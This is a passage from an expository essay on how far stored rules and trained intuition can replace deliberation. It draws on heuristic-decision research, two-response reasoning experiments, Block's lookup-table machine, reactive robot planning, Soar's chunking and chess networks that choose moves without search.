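How well take-the-best works also depends on the pattern of weights. If four cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, so take-the-best gives the same answers as the full weighted sum. Four of the twenty problems had weights of this kind. If the cues deserve equal weights, three of them should overrule one, and take-the-best will go wrong where simple counting succeeds.

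People seem to notice which kind of problem they have. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto in which participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. Their choices came to match take-the-best more often when the feedback rewarded relying on the best cue, and less often when it rewarded using a weighted sum. Participants could have worked out which strategy to use, but they could also have learned it as a rat learns to press a lever, by repeating whatever had succeeded.

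### Who chose the cues

One can object that the real reasoning happened before the rule was used, when somebody chose the cues and ordered them. Finding the best order is hard. With nine cues, each of which could count for or against a city, there are 2⁹ × 9! possible versions of the rule, or about 186 million, and nobody knows a quick method that always finds the best one.

Take-the-best does not use the best cue order, however. It ranks cues by validity, which requires only a count of each cue's right and wrong answers. Şimşek and Buckmann cite a comparison on German cities in which the best order fitted 75.8% of the pairs, the validity order 74.2% and a random order 70.0%. Learning which way a cue points is also quick. If a cue is right 80% of the time, a learner who has seen one example has an 80% chance of inferring its direction correctly, and so a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% chance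 of answering the next question correctly. After three examples her chance is 74%, close to the maximum of 80%.

The objection is stronger for the choice of cues. Even the random order used nine sensible facts about German cities that the researchers had supplied, each pointing the right way. A rule that counted the vowels in each name would presumably have done no better than chance. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005), in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*, point out that a person might learn an order of cues from experience or from a teacher, and that natural selection might supply one to an animal. Natural selection requires no deliberation, though deliberation may have contributed to an order learned in either of the other ways.

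Predicting someone's decisions with a simple rule doesn't prove that she uses it. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe a rule that checks a few facts about a case, one at a time. It typically predicted about 88% of London magistrates' bail decisions. The magistrates said they considered many other things, such as the severity of the crime. They may have used the simple rule without knowing it, but a rule that took every fact into account also predicted their decisions well.

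### A first answer and a second

Take-the-best is quick, but it still involves a series of steps. To study reasoning with less deliberation, psychologists have made people answer before they have had time to think. In a familiar account associated with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people first arrive at a tempting answer by intuition, then correct it through slower thought if they make the effort. The account predicts that people who solve a tricky problem will usually have started with a wrong answer.

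Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced the two-response experiment in 2011. In it, people give the first answer that comes to mind, then take as long as they like to give a second. Bago and De Neys ran four experiments of this kind for *Fast logic?* (2017). To prevent deliberation before the first answer, they set a short deadline, made people hold something in memory while they answered, or did both.

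Each problem had a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a person picked at random from a group of 995 accountants and 5 artists turns out to be creative, is that person more likely to be an artist or an accountant? The correct answer is "accountant", although "artist" comes easily to mind. There are 199 accountants for every artist, so the description would have to fit artists 199 times as often as accountants just to make the odds even. In other problems, people had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises when common sense suggested a different answer.

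The key measure is the share of correct final answers that were also correct at first. If, to use invented figures, 40 out of 100 answers were right both times and 10 were right only the second time, the share would be 40 out of 50, or 80%. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that Bago and De Neys tested hundreds of people and found that correction was rather rare and that people more often had the logical answer at once. With two options, some correct first answers must have been guesses, but Bago and De Neys found that people gave these answers quickly and with high confidence, so guessing is unlikely to explain most of them.

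Matthieu Raoelison, Thompson and Wim De Neys (2020) used the same method in two studies and found that people with greater cognitive capacity did better on such problems mostly by having better intuitions. Capacity correlated at 0.42 with giving a correct answer from the start, but at only 0.13 with correcting a wrong one. Squaring these correlations shows that capacity accounts for about 18% of the variation between people in the first case and under 2% in the second.

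A deadline can't guarantee that nobody deliberated, because people need a few seconds just to read the question and answer it. In the key-pressing experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, just over half a second was enough for a slower process to correct a habit. A memory task makes deliberation harder but doesn't rule it out. These experiments therefore show that people can reason correctly with very little deliberation, and it is an inference that they can do so with none.

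Practice may also explain some quick correct answers. An adult who answers "accountant" at once may have met similar puzzles before, or may have noticed during the experiment that the larger group is always the right answer. "Choose the larger group" is a simple rule that requires no grasp of probability. Later work by De Neys's group suggests that practice accounts for many correct intuitions. In 2021 Raoelison and colleagues found that pupils in their last year of school gave more correct first answers than pupils about five years younger.

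In the same year, Esther Boissin and colleagues trained people to have such intuitions. They used the bat-and-ball problem, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10; the right answer is 5 cents. After a short explanation of the solution, most participants solved new versions correctly in their first, hurried answer, and the improvement lasted at least two months. They evidently deliberated while following the explanation and could then answer without doing so again.

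Reflection also corrects intuitive errors less reliably than the familiar account implies. In 2023, Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick reported 59 studies, mainly of the bat-and-ball problem, with more than 72,000 participants. Many people kept the wrong answer even when the researchers showed them simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

### Chess in a hurry

Chess ratings make it possible to measure how much worse highly practised players perform when they have less time to think. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon examined Garry Kasparov's results when he played about half a dozen strong opponents at once. He had a fraction of his usual time for each move, yet he performed only about 100 rating points below his tournament level. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognising familiar patterns contributes much more to a grandmaster's skill than looking ahead.

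A hundred points is not negligible, however. The rating system predicts that a player who is D points stronger than his opponent will score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, counting a draw as half. For 100 points this comes to 0.64, so the unhurried Kasparov would be expected to beat the hurried one fairly comfortably over a long match.

A 2004 study by Bruce Burns used data from blitz chess tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Performance in blitz accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings, although they had less than 5% of the normal time. This is good evidence that fast processes explain much of the difference between strong and weak players. It doesn't establish that strong players lose little by hurrying, because the order of the players would be the same if everyone played 200 points worse in blitz.

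In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst measured the quality of moves directly by using a chess program to find blunders by 23 grandmasters in hundreds of games. The players made about five blunders per thousand moves in slow games and nearly seven in rapid ones, and their blunders in rapid games were also larger. The same figures could also support Gobet and Simon, since grandmasters seldom blunder even in rapid games, though a single blunder can lose a game.

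In 2012 Jerad Moxley and colleagues ran a chess study that was essentially a two-response experiment. They used a program to compare each player's first preferred move with the one he chose after thinking. Both experts and weaker players chose better moves after deliberating, on easy and hard problems alike. Chess skill thus seems to consist of coming up with a very good first idea and then checking it effectively.

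None of this shows how a grandmaster would play without any deliberation. Five minutes for forty moves allows an average of seven and a half seconds per move, which is enough time for an expert to consider several replies. Nobody can turn off a person's deliberation the way a programmer can turn off the search in a chess program and leave a trained network to choose the moves.

### When intuition deserves trust

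For some physical skills, extra thought makes experts perform worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite experiments in which expert golfers putted better when they had three seconds to play than when they had unlimited time, while novices did not. Outside sport, it is hard to know whose quick judgements to trust.

Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In 2009 they published a joint article to find out where they disagreed, and settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with good feedback. Fires and chess positions meet the first condition reasonably well, but long-term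 political events and the prices of individual shares don't, so decades of experience do little to improve forecasts of them.

Landing an aircraft meets both conditions. When geese disabled both engines of an airliner over New York in January 2009, the crew had to judge whether they could glide back to LaGuardia. Şimşek and Buckmann recount that the crew used a single cue, whether the airport stayed still in the windscreen. If the spot a pilot is aiming for rises in the windscreen, the plane will come down short of it. The crew decided they couldn't reach the airport and landed on the Hudson River. The cue depends on geometry, which doesn't change, and pilots see whether it was right every time they land.

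People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them. His predictions kept coming true, so he had good reason to trust them. Confidence therefore doesn't prove that an intuition is sound, though it is some evidence that the person wasn't guessing.

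Fire commanders think ahead as well as relying on recognition. According to Klein, they seldom compared two plans, but they often imagined how the first one would turn out and changed it if they foresaw trouble.

### The thinking that came before

The tasks people have managed with little or no deliberation at the time are mostly short ones of a familiar type, such as judging which of two groups is larger, applying a solution that someone has just explained, or finding a good move in the sort of chess position a player has studied for years. Most of these tasks required a lot of thought earlier. Neil Charness and colleagues reported in 2005 that hours of serious solitary study were the best predictor of a chess player's rating, better than hours of tournament play. Grandmasters recalled about 5,000 hours of such study in their first ten years of serious play. Much of that study is deliberation,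 because it involves working out why one move is better than another.

The amount of deliberation needed varies widely, though. Boissin's participants needed only a short explanation, because they could already do the arithmetic. A person can learn that big cities tend to have football teams just by noticing it, with no more deliberation than a rat needs to learn what a lever does.

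## How many rules a varied world requires

If someone could do all the thinking in advance, nobody would need to deliberate at the moment of choice. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine built on this principle. It passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a computer.

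A large team of programmers spends a very long time listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keeps those in which one side's replies all make sense. They might give the replies a consistent character by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a first sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

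Block's machine is a rule table in which each situation is the whole conversation up to that point. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, which produces brilliant chess but is no evidence that the man can play.

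Block concludes that behaviour alone can't make something intelligent, because it also matters how the behaviour is produced. He allows that a program could have intelligence of its own, since one that learned, or solved problems by general methods, could produce answers nobody had thought of before. He also allows that intelligent beings could work in different ways, but not by merely looking up stored replies. If he is right, an hour of perfectly sensible conversation can't logically prove that anyone deliberated during that hour.

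### A table larger than the universe

Block estimated that the list would contain about 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) gives a more detailed calculation. If the judge's messages have at most 500 characters and use mostly common words, there are about 10^367 possible messages at each turn. Over fifty exchanges, that makes (10^367)^50, or 10^18,350, conversations to prepare for (McDermott gives 10^17,500).

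In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated how long a machine could converse using only memorized replies if its memory filled the universe. He assumed that every Planck volume, a region vastly smaller than an atom, stores one bit, and that speech carries about 17 bits per second. The machine would run out of replies after 37 seconds, or after 27 if signals have to cross the memory in time for the next reply. Each further second of conversation multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000, so a universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds.

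Block replies that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. This is fair, but it defends only his conclusion about the concept of intelligence. It doesn't help anyone judge a real agent, because nothing that talks sensibly for an hour in this universe is reading from a complete table. Shieber (2006) argued that the Turing test could provide statistical rather than logical proof of intelligence, given weak assumptions about which machines can exist.

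A program that seems to converse intelligently could still be using a small set of tricks. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about two hundred lines long, that imitates a psychiatrist by looking for keywords and ranking them. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so if someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", the program may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. It fooled people in short conversations, but seldom for long if they set out to test it.

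One could try to exclude the lookup table by requiring an intelligent system to avoid exponential growth, in which each extra step multiplies the resources it needs. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. This requirement might also exclude people, whose brains may only delay exponential growth long enough for them to function.

McDermott's own objection to Block concerns how the table could be produced, not its size. If a program modelled Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to hold the conversation, automatic rules for transforming programs could in principle turn it into Block's table without a team of writers. The table would then be an optimised version of the program, and anyone who credited the program with beliefs would need a reason to deny them to the table. This is an extreme case of amortisation. But whatever one decides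 about beliefs, the table compares no options while the judge is typing, and any deliberation by the original program happened earlier.

### Counting the rows

The number of rules can grow exponentially even in situations much simpler than conversation. If a situation consists of n features that can each be present or absent, a complete table has 2ⁿ rows. Twenty features require 1,048,576 rows, and each additional feature doubles that number. If the right action depends on a history of T observations, each of m possible kinds, the table has mᵀ rows. With four kinds of observation, a history of ten requires 1,048,576 rows, and a history of twenty requires about 1.1 trillion.

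The card that Beth wrote for her new colleague needed only two lines, because his route depended only on whether the left-hand gate was shut. If the station had nineteen other yes-or-no features that didn't affect the route, the same two lines would still cover all 1,048,576 situations. A rule that mentions k of the 20 features covers 2^(20−k) situations, so one that mentions three covers 131,072. Exceptions add rules, and *Instinctive Reactions* points out that exceptions can have exceptions.

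Fewer rules are needed when different histories call for the same action. A desert ant, for example, keeps a running total of the distance and direction she has travelled from her nest, so she doesn't need a separate rule for each route that could have brought her to the same spot.

An agent that can only match rules cannot take advantage of some regularities. Suppose the colleague should turn right if an odd number of twenty possible things have gone wrong that morning. A change in any one of them changes the answer, so every rule for turning right must specify all twenty. The card would need 524,288 of these rules, plus one telling him to turn left otherwise. He could instead put a coin on the table heads up, go down the list turning it over for each thing that has gone wrong, and turn right if it ends up tails. This method needs only a couple of instructions, applied twenty times, and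 somewhere to keep the intermediate result.

Most tables have no regularity for either method to use. With 20 features and two possible actions, there are 2^1,048,576 different tables. A full list of the answers takes 1,048,576 bits, and fewer than one table in a thousand has a description even ten bits shorter, because there are too few short descriptions. Whether a small rule set is enough for an agent therefore depends on how far its tasks differ from a table filled in at random.

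### Robots without plans

Roboticists argued over this in the 1980s. Many robots of the time built a detailed internal model of the room, searched for a plan and then carried it out. The plan could be out of date if someone moved a chair in the meantime. In 1986, Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed leaving out the central model and building the controller in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. In his first robot of this kind, the bottom layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override signals in the lower ones but didn't replace them, so the robot kept avoiding obstacles as it explored.

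Herbert, a later robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected drinks cans from offices. Its hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and its arm drew back once the hand had closed. The arm also drew back if a person put a can into the hand, although nobody had written a rule for being handed a can. The can triggered the robot's next step, as the pillars do for termites.

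It is less clear how far adding layers can go. Brooks himself asked to what extent apparently complex behaviour "can emerge from simple reflexes", a question quoted in *Old Tricks, New Dogs* (Blumberg, 1996), a thesis about an animated dog. Brooks listed coherence, relevance and learning among the unsolved problems. A robot needs to persist with a task for long enough, but not too long, and each new behaviour can conflict with any of the existing ones. Ten behaviours make 45 pairs, each of which might need a rule to settle which goes first.

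*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that played a video game without building an explicit model of the game's world. The player controls a penguin chased by bees through a maze of ice blocks, and can kill a bee by kicking a block so that it slides into the bee. The program's rules refer to things by their current role, such as the bee that is chasing the penguin or the block it could kick. With ten bees and a hundred possible places for each, one rule about "the bee chasing me" could replace a thousand rules about particular bees in particular places.

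Marcel Schoppers went further in the same year with what he called universal plans. An ordinary plan is a sequence of actions, which may be useless once something interferes, whereas a universal plan specifies an action for every situation that could arise. Schoppers gave the example of a robot that stacks blocks while a baby knocks them over. The robot doesn't need to make a new plan each time, because it already has an action for any arrangement of blocks the baby leaves.

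### Too many plans for too few circuits

The objection came two years later from Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*. He pictured a universal plan as an electronic circuit of gates, each of which combines two yes-or-no signals into one. In the simplest case, the circuit has n sensors and one output, which says whether to act. There are then

2^(2ⁿ)

possible plans, but the number of circuits with g gates is at most

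16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1).

In a circuit with g gates and n sensors, each gate is one of 16 kinds. Each gate has two inputs and the circuit has one output, so there are 2g + 1 connections, each of which can come from any gate or sensor. Unless g is very large, there are far fewer circuits than plans, so most plans have no circuit of that size. A typical plan requires about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors and about 15 billion with 40, so doubling the sensors multiplies the number of gates by about 500,000.

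Ginsberg didn't object to preparing for every likely event, and he thought approximate universal plans were reasonable for walking or playing a video game. But an agent with such a plan can't use extra thinking time to improve a poor answer. He illustrated this with Schoppers's baby. If a robot's rules mention only blocks, and the baby moves the first block whenever the robot fetches the second, the robot will keep putting the first one back, much as the digger wasp kept fetching her cricket. A person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. Whether that is sensible depends on where the baby is and whose it is, and each such consideration adds features to the table.

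Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), pointing out that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. But real images are full of structure, and he saw every reason to expect the link between perception and action to be structured too. He also pointed out that Pengi keeps some information from moment to moment, so it can respond differently to the same sensor readings.

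Ginsberg had offered a test case, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 9!, or 362,880, arrangements to start from. Chapman wrote a program in a day that could copy any stack, and showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements. He named it Blockhead, a name that philosophers also use for Block's machine, though the two have nothing else in common. Its rules fit in a circuit of 152 gates, which directs a visual system that can put a few markers on the scene and move them about. In outline, it works like this:

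1. Put a marker on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
2. Find a block with the same letter and put a second marker on it.
3. Run a third marker up to the top of whatever is piled on that block. If there is anything on it, move the top block to the table and repeat this step.
4. Put the cleared block on the new stack.
5. Move the first marker up one block. If it is now over empty space, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

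Blockhead never needs to represent which blocks are in the way, only that something is, so 152 gates are enough for 10^56 arrangements. That count excludes the visual system, which does much of the processing and, as Chapman says, took its information directly from the program's own record of the blocks instead of from a picture. Ginsberg had warned that a universal plan can look small because someone has built the answer into the sensors. This criticism only partly applies to Blockhead, since finding and following objects is useful for many other tasks.

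A better explanation of Blockhead's success is that its task doesn't require looking ahead, because any block can go on the table and so no move ruins the stack. Ginsberg's other example, a winning combination in chess, is different because moving one piece by a single square can change which move is best. Chapman accepted that many tasks require plans, and that Pengi was "blind in the face of certain sorts of novel situations" and didn't improve with practice.

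### When small plans must be slow

Ginsberg's counting shows that a typical plan is large, although Chapman's program shows that a useful one can be small. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Peter Jonsson and Backstrom proved that for some simple kinds of structured task, no plan that is both small and fast can always reach the goal when the goal is reachable. Here, "small" and "fast" mean that the plan's size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof relies on an unproven assumption that most computer scientists accept.

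One example amounts to a row of switches, each of which the agent can set to on or off only once. The goal is to meet a long list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off". The right setting for the first switch depends on whether any combination of settings for the others can then meet every condition. The rules of the task are short and regular, but they don't provide a short rule for choosing the first setting.

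Dropping either the size or the speed requirement makes the problem easy to solve in principle. With an exponentially large table arranged as a tree of yes-or-no questions, finding an answer takes one question per fact. A small program can instead search for a complete plan at every step and take only the plan's first action, though it may be extremely slow.

The slow program must always look for the shortest plan, or it can get stuck in a loop. Suppose an agent wants to open a door. When the lamp is off, it plans to switch the lamp on and then open the door, and when the lamp is on, it plans to switch the lamp off and then open the door. Both plans work, but an agent that makes a new plan after every action will switch the lamp on and off forever.

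Even stacking blocks becomes hard if the agent must use as few moves as possible. Jonsson and Backstrom cite a 1994 proof by Bart Selman that, under a similar assumption, small and fast plans can't always produce the shortest solution. Blockhead avoids this problem because it only has to finish the stack, however many moves that takes.

### What the senses leave out

In 1991 the cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks with a different objection. He accepted that a surprising amount of activity might run on perception and simple control, but argued that some tasks depend on information that isn't there to be sensed. Someone who takes precautions against a future danger is responding to something that hasn't happened. Dealing with other people often means predicting what they will do, and following a new recipe means applying general advice to one's own kitchen.

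Memory supplies some of the missing information. A digger wasp at one burrow can't see her other eight nests, but she can return to them. Blockhead uses markers to keep track of its progress. Neither is limited to responding to what is in front of it, so Kirsh's objection is strongest against controllers that keep no record of the past.

It is harder to give an agent information about what would happen if it acted differently, because there may be no past event to remember. Kirsh's example is rearranging a refrigerator to make room for a new pot. With only a few jars, one can push things about until the pot fits, as the termites' method would suggest. When mistakes are serious or permanent, as with the switches, it is better to work through the moves mentally first, unless someone has already stored the answer.

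### Turning searches into rules

An agent can also add rules as it goes, storing answers only to problems it has met. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom built this into Soar, a program they developed in the 1980s as a general model of intelligence. Soar acts on its rules as long as they settle what to do. When they don't, it treats the choice as a new problem and searches for an answer. It then traces which facts the answer depended on and stores a new rule that leads straight from those facts to the answer, a process called chunking. The next time the same facts hold, Soar can act without a search.

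Suppose Beth learns in the same way from the morning when the left-hand bus was five minutes late and she turned right. Her new rule is "If the left-hand bus is five minutes late and the tram is on time, turn right." It was raining that morning, but she didn't use the rain in her calculation, so the rule doesn't include it and also works on dry days. If the bus is only four minutes late, the rule doesn't apply, and she has to add up the times again even though the answer is the same.

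One might expect an agent like this to get steadily faster, but it can slow down, because it has to check which of its rules apply before it can use any of them. Researchers call this the utility problem. Steven Minton, who studied it in another learning program in the 1980s, estimated the value of a rule as

utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of matching.

Suppose a rule applies in one decision out of a hundred and saves 200 milliseconds of search each time. The average saving is 2 milliseconds per decision. If checking the rule takes 3 milliseconds at every decision, the program would run faster without it. Minton's program therefore estimated the value of its rules and discarded those that took more time to check than they saved.

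Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom found in 1990 that a few "expensive chunks", learned rules that take a lot of computation to match, could cause much of the slowdown in Soar. If a rule has six conditions and any of ten objects might fit each one, the program may have to try up to a million combinations to find out whether the rule applies. Matching the rule then requires the kind of search it was meant to save. To prevent this, the researchers restricted what rules could express, which makes matching faster but can mean that the program needs more rules to cover the same situations.

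Better matching methods also help. In 1995 Robert Doorenbos reported a method that greatly reduced the slowdown in programs that had learned 100,000 rules or more. The utility problem therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on the number of rules, but an agent still needs a way to find the right one quickly.

### Enough storage and enough past

The philosopher Aaron Sloman argued, in papers from the 1990s onwards, that evolved, stored reactions could in principle produce all the outward behaviour of an animal that deliberates. This would work only if the animal's brain had room for all the reactions and its ancestors had met enough of the relevant situations for those reactions to evolve. In a varied world neither condition is likely to hold, which could lead natural selection to favour deliberation.

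Even if an animal can easily store a rule for every situation, acquiring all the rules takes many encounters. Suppose there are 1,048,576 equally common situations, and each calls for its own reaction. After that many encounters, about 37% of the situations will still not have come up, and it takes about 15 million encounters on average to meet them all. A single encounter is also rarely enough for natural selection to establish a rule, because selection preserves a reaction only if it improves the animal's chances often enough to matter.

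The number of rules a brain must store and the number of situations its ancestors must have met both fall sharply if one reaction covers many situations. Any regularities shorten the set of rules that has to fit in the brain, and the ancestors need to have met only enough cases to shape those rules. Sloman's argument is therefore strong for tasks like the row of switches and weak for tasks like stacking blocks. It gives a reason why deliberation might evolve but doesn't show that any particular animal needs it.

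Amortisation saves computation at the time of choice but requires memory and training, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the answers will be used. Suppose it takes ten seconds to work out the best action in a situation and almost no time to look it up. Filling a table of 1,048,576 rows would take about 121 days. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions in its life could work out each one as it arose in a total of about 28 hours. For that agent alone, filling the table would take about a hundred times as much computation as it saved. The table would save computation overall if more than about a hundred such agents shared it, as copies of a program can and as animals do through inheritance. It may also be worthwhile for a single agent that can't wait ten seconds, such as an animal that has just seen a predator.

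An agent can also store answers for common situations and deliberate about the rest. Ginsberg discusses a proposal by Nils Nilsson to make "plan" one of the actions in the table of stored answers. Chapman thought that simply joining a reactive system to a conventional planner would combine their worst features, because reactive systems were short-sighted and conventional planners were far too slow. Ginsberg was more sympathetic, but he pointed out that the table must then mark the situations in which its stored answer isn't good enough. Someone has to identify those situations in advance, including ones nobody has met.

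## Game-playing networks that choose moves without search

Chess has more than 10^40 possible positions, so no rule table could hold a move for each, and for decades strong chess programs had to find their moves by search. Engineers can now remove the search and still have a strong player, a neural network that turns a position into a move in a fixed number of steps. Its playing strength measures how much deliberation training can replace, and researchers can examine the network to see whether any deliberation still happens inside it.

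### Copying a search engine's estimates

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

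The network is a transformer, the type behind most language models, and has 270 million parameters. It takes a position and one legal move, written as a row of symbols, and outputs a probability for each of 128 equal ranges between a 0% and a 100% chance of winning. Training adjusts the parameters so that more of the probability falls in or near the range that contains Stockfish's estimate.

To turn these probabilities into one value, the program multiplies each by the middle of its range and adds up the results. Suppose there were only four ranges, with middles at 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. If the network gave them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the move's value would be 60%. The program does this for each legal move, of which there are usually about thirty, and plays the one with the highest value without ever generating the opponent's reply.

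### Two ratings for one network

The network's Elo rating was 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. An Elo rating summarises a player's results against a particular group of opponents. Players gain points when they score better than the ratings predicted and lose points when they score worse. The predictions depend only on the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change the predictions. The same rating can therefore represent different strengths in two groups that seldom play each other.

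Ruoss and colleagues suggest two more reasons for the gap. Programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than people do, and they play on in hopeless positions where people resign. Playing on helps the programs because the network can be bad at finishing a won game. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so a mate in three moves and a mate in five look equally good. Because the network has no memory of its last move, it may begin one winning plan and then switch to another, like the agent that kept turning a lamp on and off instead of opening the door.

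To prevent this, the researchers used Stockfish whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99%. If Stockfish also evaluated the position as won, it chose one of those five moves. The player rated 2895 therefore used a little search, but only to finish games it had practically won.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) call such networks master-level rather than "grandmaster", which they think overstates the evidence. The networks' ratings against people come from online blitz, where ratings run well above those in face-to-face tournaments. Miłosz and colleagues know of only one other record, a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where human opponents would have time to deliberate.

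The comparison with Stockfish is more reliable because both played in the same tournament. With the same 50 milliseconds per legal move that it had when producing the training data, Stockfish earned a rating of 2711, which was 412 points above the network's. Training gave the network much of Stockfish's skill, but by the formula used earlier for human players, it should score only about 0.085 points per game against Stockfish, equivalent to one draw and five losses in six games.

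### Why memory can't explain the result

Ruoss and colleagues also tested the network on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, which are positions with one clearly best line of play. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. The network solved 95.4% of them, and Stockfish solved 99.8%.

Only 1.33% of the puzzles began from a position in the training data. Memorizing those positions would have helped with the first move of about 133 puzzles, but the network solved about 9,540. In a test on ordinary games, 14.7% of positions were in the training data, but these were mostly from the opening, where players often repeat the same moves.

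The network is also too small to have stored each value in its training data separately. Even at 32 bits per parameter, it holds about 8.6 billion bits, or roughly half a bit for each of the 15.3 billion move values. It must have learned something more general, which could be a large stock of patterns, a short internal version of search, or both.

Search needs successive steps, and a deeper network can carry out more of them. Among smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with 2 layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, those with 8 solved 79.5% and those with 16 solved 81.3%. Going to 32 layers gave no further gain. This is only weak evidence that the networks search internally, because recognising a complicated pattern also needs successive steps.

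### Trading search for training

In 2021 Andy Jones measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. He used programs modelled on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The network in such a program produces a policy, which gives each move a probability, and an estimate of who is winning. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore possible continuations, and returns most often to the moves that turn out well.

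Training then moves the policy closer to the results of the search. If the search makes 600 visits, with 450 to one move, 120 to a second and 30 to a third, the policy's targets are 75%, 20% and 5%. A better policy makes the next search more effective, and that search supplies better targets.

Jones trained many neural-network programs to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He found that a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one network run per move. At that rate, a program that runs its network 225 times per move could play as well without search if it were trained with a hundred times as much computation. Jones used small boards, and the rate may be different in chess.

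So far, training has not made search unnecessary in chess. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's principles, was rated 2292 using its policy alone and 2858 using a search of 400 simulations per move. With that gap, the version without search would be expected to score less than 4% against the version with it.

A network design suited to chess can reduce the computation needed to play well. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, gave their network a flexible way to represent how squares relate to one another, since a bishop may affect a distant square on its diagonal more than the square next to it. In a single forward pass, the network gives a probability for every possible move. When it played the most probable move, it was rated 2347, compared with 2299 for the network of Ruoss and colleagues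 on the same scale, and used about a thirtieth of the computation. Both networks solved 93.5% of the puzzles, although the older network's own paper reports 95.4%.

The program that scores every legal move compares options by their estimated outcomes, so it deliberates in the same limited sense as a person who uses take-the-best to decide which city is larger. But little of its strength seems to depend on this comparison. When Monroe and Chalmers had their own network score the position after each legal move, its rating rose by only 38 points, to 2385. A single forward pass already accounted for most of the network's skill, so any deliberation that matters must happen inside that pass.

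### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

Training a network to imitate a search may not be the best way to prepare it to play without one. Miłosz and colleagues point out that how often a search visits a move is only a rough guide to how good the move is for a player that can't search. The positions in the training games are also a poor match for those the network will face, because a player with search reaches different positions from a weaker player without it.

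They therefore took a released Leela network, rated 2374, and had it play against itself with no search at all. The training rule compares the network's estimates before and after a move:

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s).

Here v(s) is the expected score of the player about to move in position s, counting a draw as half a point, and s′ is the position after the move, when it is the opponent's turn. Suppose the network estimates its own score at 0.60 before a move and the opponent's score at 0.30 after it. Its own expected score is then 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so A is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 and training makes the move more likely. When A is negative, training makes the move less likely.

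The preferred version includes another term that penalises the network for abandoning moves the original policy rated as promising. Without any such restraint, the network came to play a single opening line 99.9% of the time.

After 2,000 training steps, the gains were small. Accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles, and from 77% to 81% on positions with a forced mate in four. The highest-rated version gained about 17 rating points, and in 1,000 games against the original it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. Miłosz and colleagues warn that picking the best of many versions probably exaggerates this gain.

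A copy of the original network trained on puzzle solutions alone solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, which it had not seen before. It improved from 60% to 68% on the hardest ones, but its rating fell by 258 points. Against the original network it won 169 games, drew 101 and lost 730, a score of about 22%.

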